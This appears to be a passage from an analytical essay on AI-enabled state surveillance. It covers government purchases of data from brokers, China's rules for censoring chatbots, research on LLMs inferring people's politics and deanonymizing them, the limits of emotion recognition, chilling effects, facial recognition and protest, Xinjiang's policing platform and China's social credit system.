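A record that a company collects for profit can still end up with the police. Lyon points to the documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, which showed that the US National Security Agency was getting telephone records from Verizon and mining the customer data of the large internet companies. In such cases the government uses a legal power to demand the data. It can also buy the data, usually with fewer formalities.

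Location data shows how a purchase works:

1. Someone installs a free app, say for weather forecasts, and lets it use the phone's location.
2. When the app has an advertising space to fill, it sends the location and the phone's advertising number to an automated auction. Many companies receive these details, including ones that lose the auction.
3. Data brokers collect the records from auctions, or directly from apps, and combine them. The records usually carry no name, but the place where a phone spends every night generally gives away its owner.
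4. A contractor loads the records into a search tool and sells access to a government agency. An official can then pick a building, see which phones were there on a given day, and follow one of them home.

Officials often need no warrant to buy personal data from brokers. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts what phone and internet companies may give the government, but it was written in 1986 and does not cover most data brokers. *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court's ruling on phone locations, concerned records that the police had compelled a phone company to produce. Agencies have argued that the ruling does not apply to data on open sale, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

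In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Customs and Border Protection had bought records of domestic flights from a data broker owned by the major airlines. The records included passengers' names, full itineraries and payment details, and the contract barred the agency from revealing their source. The broker later said it would close the programme. 404 Media also reported that year that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had bought access to a tool with daily location data from hundreds of millions of phones. In March 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, confirmed to a Senate committee that the bureau buys commercially available data too.

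US intelligence agencies buy so much of this data that they have a common policy on it, the *IC Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024), from ODNI, the office that oversees them. In April 2025 ODNI invited companies to build a single platform through which all the agencies could buy and search commercial data. According to the invitation (BidNet Direct, 2025), agencies keep paying different vendors for the same or similar data. Biometric Update's *ODNI launches IC data consortium solicitation to reform commercial data acquisition* describes the aim as secure and compliant access. The invitation establishes that the separate purchases were already routine, though it does not prove that anyone has built the platform.

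Solove (2026) concludes in *Privacy in Authoritarian Times* that company and government surveillance are "two sides of the same coin", and that a law against one will fail unless it also covers the other. He is writing about governments that use personal data against immigrants, critics and people seeking abortions. His view has changed considerably since 2001, when he thought there was only a remote possibility that anyone would later review and disclose the contents of a marketing database.

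It makes no difference to a person the police are looking for that an advertiser collected the data first. Zuboff and Lyon are right about who does most of the watching, but this is less reassuring than it seems, because the state gets a tracking device it did not have to pay for or install. The system still differs from Oceania in one respect, which is that the Party advertises its surveillance on posters. An agency that secretly buys data can use it to catch people, but cannot frighten those who do not know about the purchases.

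### Pleasure and trivia

Aldous Huxley, who had briefly taught Orwell at Eton, thought fear was an outdated way to rule. His novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes a state that breeds people in incubators for their place in society, conditions them as infants and keeps them content with casual sex and a drug called soma. In his letter of October 1949, he called the Party's philosophy sadism and doubted that "the policy of the boot-on-the-face" could go on indefinitely. He expected rulers to find "less arduous and wasteful ways" to satisfy their lust for power, and to discover within a generation that conditioning and hypnosis could make people love their servitude. TeachPrivacy, Solove's company blog, reprints most of the letter.

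Neil Postman, a media critic at New York University, applied the comparison to American television in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), a book about the possibility that Huxley was right. He wrote that Orwell feared people who would ban books and rulers who would hide the truth, while Huxley feared that nobody would want to read a book and that the truth would drown "in a sea of irrelevance".

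Huxley's argument is mainly about efficiency, and AI weakens it. If software can replace the guards and informers, terror may become efficient enough to compete with soma. The two novels also overlap more than Postman allows. Beer, football and machine-made songs keep the proles quiet, while the Party reserves pain and Newspeak for its own members. Solove, in his blog post, thinks both writers were right but left out companies. He also says he used to find Orwell's lying slogans and "2+2=5" too exaggerated to take seriously, but now they seem realistic to him.

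### What Chinese chatbots may say

China's government censors chatbots in detail, which it would have no need to do if distraction were enough to control people. Its rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values", and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or damages the country's image.

A technical standard from February 2024 sets out how developers must check this. They must keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When the model is tested on a random sample of 1,000 questions from the bank, at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. It must refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of another set, which includes questions about China's political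 system, history and heroes. The model therefore has to give acceptable answers on some political subjects, and a developer cannot pass by making it avoid politics altogether.

For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused 36 per cent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while the GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3 per cent. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. One described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in custody, as a Japanese scientist. The models in the study are several generations old, so the percentages may have changed, but the rules that encourage such refusals remain.

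Censoring a chatbot with a list of keywords has little in common with Newspeak, which is supposed to make a forbidden thought impossible to express. The chatbot has to recognise a question about the Tiananmen Square massacre in order to refuse it, and the user has already had the thought. The keyword list is nearly the reverse of the Newspeak dictionary that Syme works on, because it preserves every word that the state would like people to forget.

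The resemblance to Winston's job is closer. He invents a hero, Comrade Ogilvy, to replace Withers, and Ogilvy is much like the Japanese scientist. But Winston forges on purpose, while the model may only have been filling a gap, since censors had already removed much about Liu from the Chinese web pages such models learn from. The Party also destroys every original, which China cannot do abroad. Anyone can download DeepSeek's model, and in February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version it had retrained to answer the censored questions.

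The Chinese government also uses distraction. In 2017 Pan, with Gary King and Margaret Roberts, estimated that the government was fabricating about 448 million social media posts a year. Most of them avoided argument and changed the subject, often by praising the country. This is Postman's sea of irrelevance, but a government was filling it deliberately while also censoring.

Censors have an advantage over Orwell's Ministry of Truth when users inside China rely on a chatbot. To change one forecast, the Party has to rewrite it, reprint the newspaper and burn the old copies, and a stray copy can still expose the change. Winston once held such a clipping, but burned it out of fear. A chatbot writes a new answer for each person who asks, so its developer can change what millions of people read by updating one model, and few will have kept the old answer to compare.

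## What the evidence says about the points in dispute

Amodei's list of dissenters would help a government only if software could work out what people think. The telescreen controls people only if being watched changes what they do, and Clare's idea of a regime that never falls depends on AI surveillance keeping rulers in power. Researchers have tested parts of all three claims, and the results do not all support the same side.

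### Can machines tell what people think?

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, gave language models posts by Americans whose politics the researchers already knew, and asked the models whether each person leaned Republican or Democratic. The posts came from 3,511 Debate.org users who had stated their party and about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments were popular in a Republican or a Democratic forum. The researchers removed everything the Reddit users had written in those two forums.

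GPT-4o, the better model at guessing people's party from their posts on non-political subjects, scored 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since each sample had nearly equal numbers from the two parties, it was wrong about roughly three in ten debaters and one in five Reddit users. It did better with posts about religion than with posts about sport or music. Its stated confidence was also some guide to its accuracy. It did no better than chance on the texts where its confidence was lowest and scored above 0.8 on those where it was highest.

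GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may well do better. But the test was easier than the one a secret police force would face, because it had only two possible answers and everyone in the sample, unlike Winston, had shown their politics somewhere in public.

Plain facts about people are easier to infer than opinions. *GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a system that infers attributes such as age, income and occupation from a person's posts. It was right 86.7 per cent of the time on one benchmark and 84.6 per cent on another. For more than 98 per cent of its guesses, it also cited the posts that supported them. Its designers want people to be able to delete the few posts that reveal these attributes, but the citations would be just as useful to an interrogator.

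Software can also work out who wrote anonymous posts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, removed the names and links, and had an AI agent try to identify them. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at $1 to $4 a profile. The researchers acknowledge that people who link to their own LinkedIn pages are easier to find than people who are hiding. They also think the agent noticed nothing that a skilled investigator would have missed. The agent was much cheaper, as expected from the argument about paying the watchers.

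Reading faces, the method the Party's scientists were working on, has been less successful. In 2019, Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists reviewed more than 1,000 findings and concluded that facial expressions are an unreliable guide to feelings. Barrett says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report* that people scowl only about 25 per cent of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when concentrating.

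Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled the studies that had measured both how strongly people felt an emotion and how strongly their faces showed it, and found a correlation of 0.30. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), pointed out that this is a large effect by the standards of social psychology. Both papers can be right. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that faces and feelings are connected, but it accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation, so it is not much help in judging what a particular person in front of a screen feels.

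Better software does not remove the difficulty of inferring feelings from faces. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that AI models can now agree with experts about the emotion on a face more closely than the experts agree with each other. But most of those faces were computer-generated portraits, and the real photographs showed people posing. Labeling a pose correctly identifies what the person wanted to show, which may not be what they felt.

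*Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a simulated self-driving car braked hard for a pedestrian. Of the 24 passengers whose faces the software could analyse, 15 showed no detectable reaction and 8 looked happy. Fear was never the main expression, although the passengers had reported discomfort by turning a knob. Sweat tracked the discomfort better, but people also sweat from motion sickness or mental effort.

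Governments are using the technology despite these doubts. Yeung reported for CNN in December 2025 that China was using AI to monitor the moods of prison inmates (*China's censorship and surveillance were already intense. AI is turbocharging those systems*).

### What a list of suspects would contain

Suppose a detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of dissidents and 95 per cent of everyone else, which is better than anything in these studies. A government applies it to a million people, of whom 1,000 are dissidents. It flags 950 of the dissidents, but it also flags 5 per cent of the other 999,000 people, which is 49,950. The resulting list has 50,900 names, and fewer than one in fifty belongs to a dissident. If the detector were right 80 per cent of the time, roughly GPT-4o's record on Reddit, the list would include about 200,000 people who are not dissidents.

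Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, and people usually cite it as a reason not to build such a system. A regime that did not mind false accusations could still find the list valuable, because it would cut the number of people to investigate from a million to about 51,000. Running a second test on that list, equally accurate and with unrelated errors, would leave about 3,400 names, and more than a quarter of them would be real dissidents. In practice the errors would be related, because someone whose posts look disloyal to one model will often look disloyal to the next.

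Punishing everyone on the first list, by contrast, would mean arresting one person in twenty. People would still have a reason to conform out of fear, since a dissident would have a 95 per cent chance of arrest and a loyal citizen 5 per cent, but only if they could avoid the list by behaving differently. If the detector was in fact picking out accents or religions, obedience would not protect them. The regime would also make enemies of some 50,000 families who had given it no trouble.

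On ordinary text, the evidence partly supports Amodei's forecast. Software can already sort people by their politics cheaply and better than chance, but not accurately enough to be trusted about any one person. Nobody has shown that it can detect opinions that people carefully conceal. To test this decisively, researchers could collect the private views of people with good reason to hide them, under a guarantee of anonymity, and see whether a model could recover those views from what they say in public.

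### Does being watched change what people do?

Edward Snowden's leaks of June 2013 gave researchers a natural experiment, because millions of people learned at the same time that the US government might be recording what they did online. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban", over 32 months. Views fell by about 20 per cent after the leaks, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, so this is a chilling effect in the strict sense, meaning that people were deterred from a lawful activity.

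An obvious weakness of the design is that readers' interest in terrorism depends on the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing had taken place only two months before the leaks. Penney's comparison articles showed no similar drop, which helps, but they were not about terrorism. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries and also found that people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. But Sören Preibusch, then at Microsoft Research, reported in 2015 that interest in privacy tools rose after the leaks and soon fell back. People seem to have become a little more careful about what they looked up, without doing much to hide it.

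The stakes are higher under an authoritarian government, and the results are more mixed. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) describes a study of Saudi Arabia by Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel. Online activists whom the government had jailed or tortured criticised it less after their release. But Google searches for their names rose, and their followers became more hostile to the government.

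Krakowski (2022) goes further and argues that being watched can drive people to protest. He and Anselm Hager had studied secret police files from communist Poland. Communities with secret police officers held more protests than others but committed less sabotage. The police might have placed officers where there was already unrest, so Hager and Krakowski also looked at places where the secret police had recruited the local priest. The Church had not assigned these priests to their parishes for political reasons, and the result held. They think surveillance made people angry and gave them a reason to show openly which side they were on.

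The largest recent test is *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, presented in August 2026. It used software to search 8.2 million street-view images of China for surveillance cameras, and compared the cameras' positions with those of 136,330 protests. The most heavily watched places had fewer protests within 200 metres of the cameras. There were some signs that protests had moved to between 200 and 400 metres away, and beyond that the cameras made no difference. Cities with more cameras did not reliably have fewer protests.

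The cameras affected behaviour as Bentham would have expected, but people could go where there were none, much as Winston and Julia do when they go to the wood. This is a problem for the view that the telescreen is a complete system of control. However, Oceania puts a screen in every Party member's home, and no study has measured the effect of surveillance that thorough. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) describes citizens' reactions even to China's existing surveillance as understudied.

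Existing studies show that surveillance changes behaviour, often modestly and sometimes in the opposite direction from the one the ruler wants. They give little support to Goldstein's claim that surveillance can enforce uniform opinion. To settle the question, researchers would need a government that introduced surveillance in some districts before others for arbitrary reasons, and a way of recording both what residents did and what they privately believed over several years.

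### Does AI surveillance keep rulers in power?

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provided the first systematic evidence. It combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts, including purchases from facial-recognition companies. After unrest, the local police bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras. Police forces that had bought more AI later hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs.

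Finding out whether the purchases worked was harder, because the police bought most where they expected trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest, whatever the police have bought. They identified the conditions that tend to go with unrest, then checked what happened when those conditions arrived. Where the police had already built up more facial recognition, the same weather produced less unrest. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect.

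The companies benefited too. Two years after its first contract with the police in a place with recent unrest, a typical company had produced about 49 per cent more software, including products for ordinary businesses. The title refers to this cycle, in which spending on repression improves AI and better AI makes repression easier.

The study is careful, but its scope is narrower than its title suggests. Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests, and the rest were demands and threats. The technology was facial recognition from before 2020, which could not be used to assess a person's loyalty from the content of a message. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. Less unrest in a prefecture also does not establish that the regime will last longer.

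Later work has mostly agreed with them about facial recognition. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* reports that cities that had bought it had markedly fewer protests, especially where many cameras fed it. The researchers think the police use it to pick out organisers before a protest can grow. This is only a correlation, and cities that buy facial recognition may differ in other ways. Moscow offers an example of the method. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes Sfera, a facial-recognition system in the Moscow metro that the authorities introduced as a convenient way to pay fares. By 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Former protesters also reported arrests just before public holidays, when they had not yet done anything.

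Han Zhang, whose research appears in the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), argues that information alone does not prevent protest. Dictators depend on local police and neighbourhood officials to act on it, and until recently could barely tell whether those people were doing their rounds. Zhang calls his model a "two-layer panopticon" because the state can watch its agents as well as its citizens. Watching the agents is the more Orwellian layer, since the Party also aims its telescreens mainly at the people who work for it. The model also suggests that AI has so far made human enforcers easier to supervise but not unnecessary.

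The protests of November 2022 show the limits and the uses of China's surveillance system. Although the country had hundreds of millions of cameras, crowds in several cities demonstrated against pandemic lockdowns, and some people called on Xi Jinping to resign. The police did not prevent the protests, but they traced many of the participants afterwards, partly through their phones. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability*, a 2026 commentary from the Austrian institute oiip, describes identification after a protest as a deterrent to the next one. But within weeks the government had also dropped most of the lockdown rules.

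This evidence favours the view that AI strengthens autocrats, but it is far from showing that AI could make a regime permanent, as Clare worries. Testing that would mean comparing autocracies that use AI with similar governments that lack it, to see how each fares in the crises that usually bring regimes down, such as a lost war, an economic collapse or a disputed succession. There have been too few cases to tell.

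### Xinjiang

The closest real match to Oceania is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police data system in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people, live. According to Sania and colleagues, it combines biometric and medical records, electricity and water use, people's locations, their digital communications and records of second-hand car sales. Some of the cameras that feed it run software designed to recognise Uyghur faces, and officials add their own reports, for example that someone has given money to a mosque.

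In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the phone app that officers used with the platform. The app told them to investigate 36 types of people, and treated it as suspicious to use too much electricity, avoid the front door or not mix with the neighbours. Orwell's Thought Police similarly distrust a taste for solitude. The government also sent more than a million officials to stay in people's homes, where they could ask the children about their parents' religion.

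According to a police bulletin that journalists obtained in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Within days, the authorities had sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the camps, and detained another 706 as criminal suspects, together about two thirds of those flagged. The base-rate problem did not stop the government from acting on the list, because officials were prepared to lock up people who had broken no law.

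Sania and colleagues report that the part of the system that decides whom to detain relies on simple rules rather than machine learning, even though advanced software collects much of the data. A state with data, rules and enough police can therefore imprison people in huge numbers without a machine that understands them. Better AI could still extend the system. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, found that the government was paying for language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, with the stated purpose of monitoring text, video and audio in those languages. Companies had little commercial reason to build them.

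In Xinjiang, the Chinese authorities singled out a minority that had almost no share in power, whereas the Party in the novel mainly watches its own members. The camps are more like the novel's Ministry of Love, because their purpose was to change what the inmates believed.

### The social credit system

People outside China more often call the social credit system Orwellian. It has no single national score that rises and falls with everything a citizen does, though that is how they imagine it, and Sania and colleagues mention it in passing as an AI system for "behavioral scoring". The government's 2014 plan covered a loose collection of projects, many of them about whether companies pay their taxes and obey safety rules. Some cities tried giving residents points, mostly tied to small rewards, and Alibaba ran a private score that worked much like a loyalty scheme. When the central government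 issued new guidelines in March 2025, it was still trying to get the different parts to work together.

The most severe part of China's social credit system is a blacklist of people who have not obeyed a court judgment, usually by failing to pay a debt. They are banned from buying plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains, and by the end of 2018 the authorities had blocked about 17.5 million attempted flight purchases. The ban requires a shared list and very little AI, but it can still hurt critics of the government. Liu Hu, an investigative journalist who had lost a defamation case, found out he was on the list when he tried to book a flight in 2017, an experience at least as close to Kafka's *The Trial* as to Orwell's telescreen.

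Governments sometimes encourage the exaggeration. In 2018 the *New York Times* visited a crossing in Xiangyang where a large screen displayed the faces of jaywalkers. Residents thought it recognised faces instantly, but the pictures appeared days later, after officials had gone through them by hand. In Ningbo the same year, a similar system identified a well-known businesswoman as a jaywalker after detecting her face in an advertisement on the side of a bus. Online censorship also still depends on people for political judgement, according to Ryan and colleagues, who looked at more than 100 job advertisements for censors. They concluded that AI now does much of the work, and they expect the dependence on human reviewers to change.
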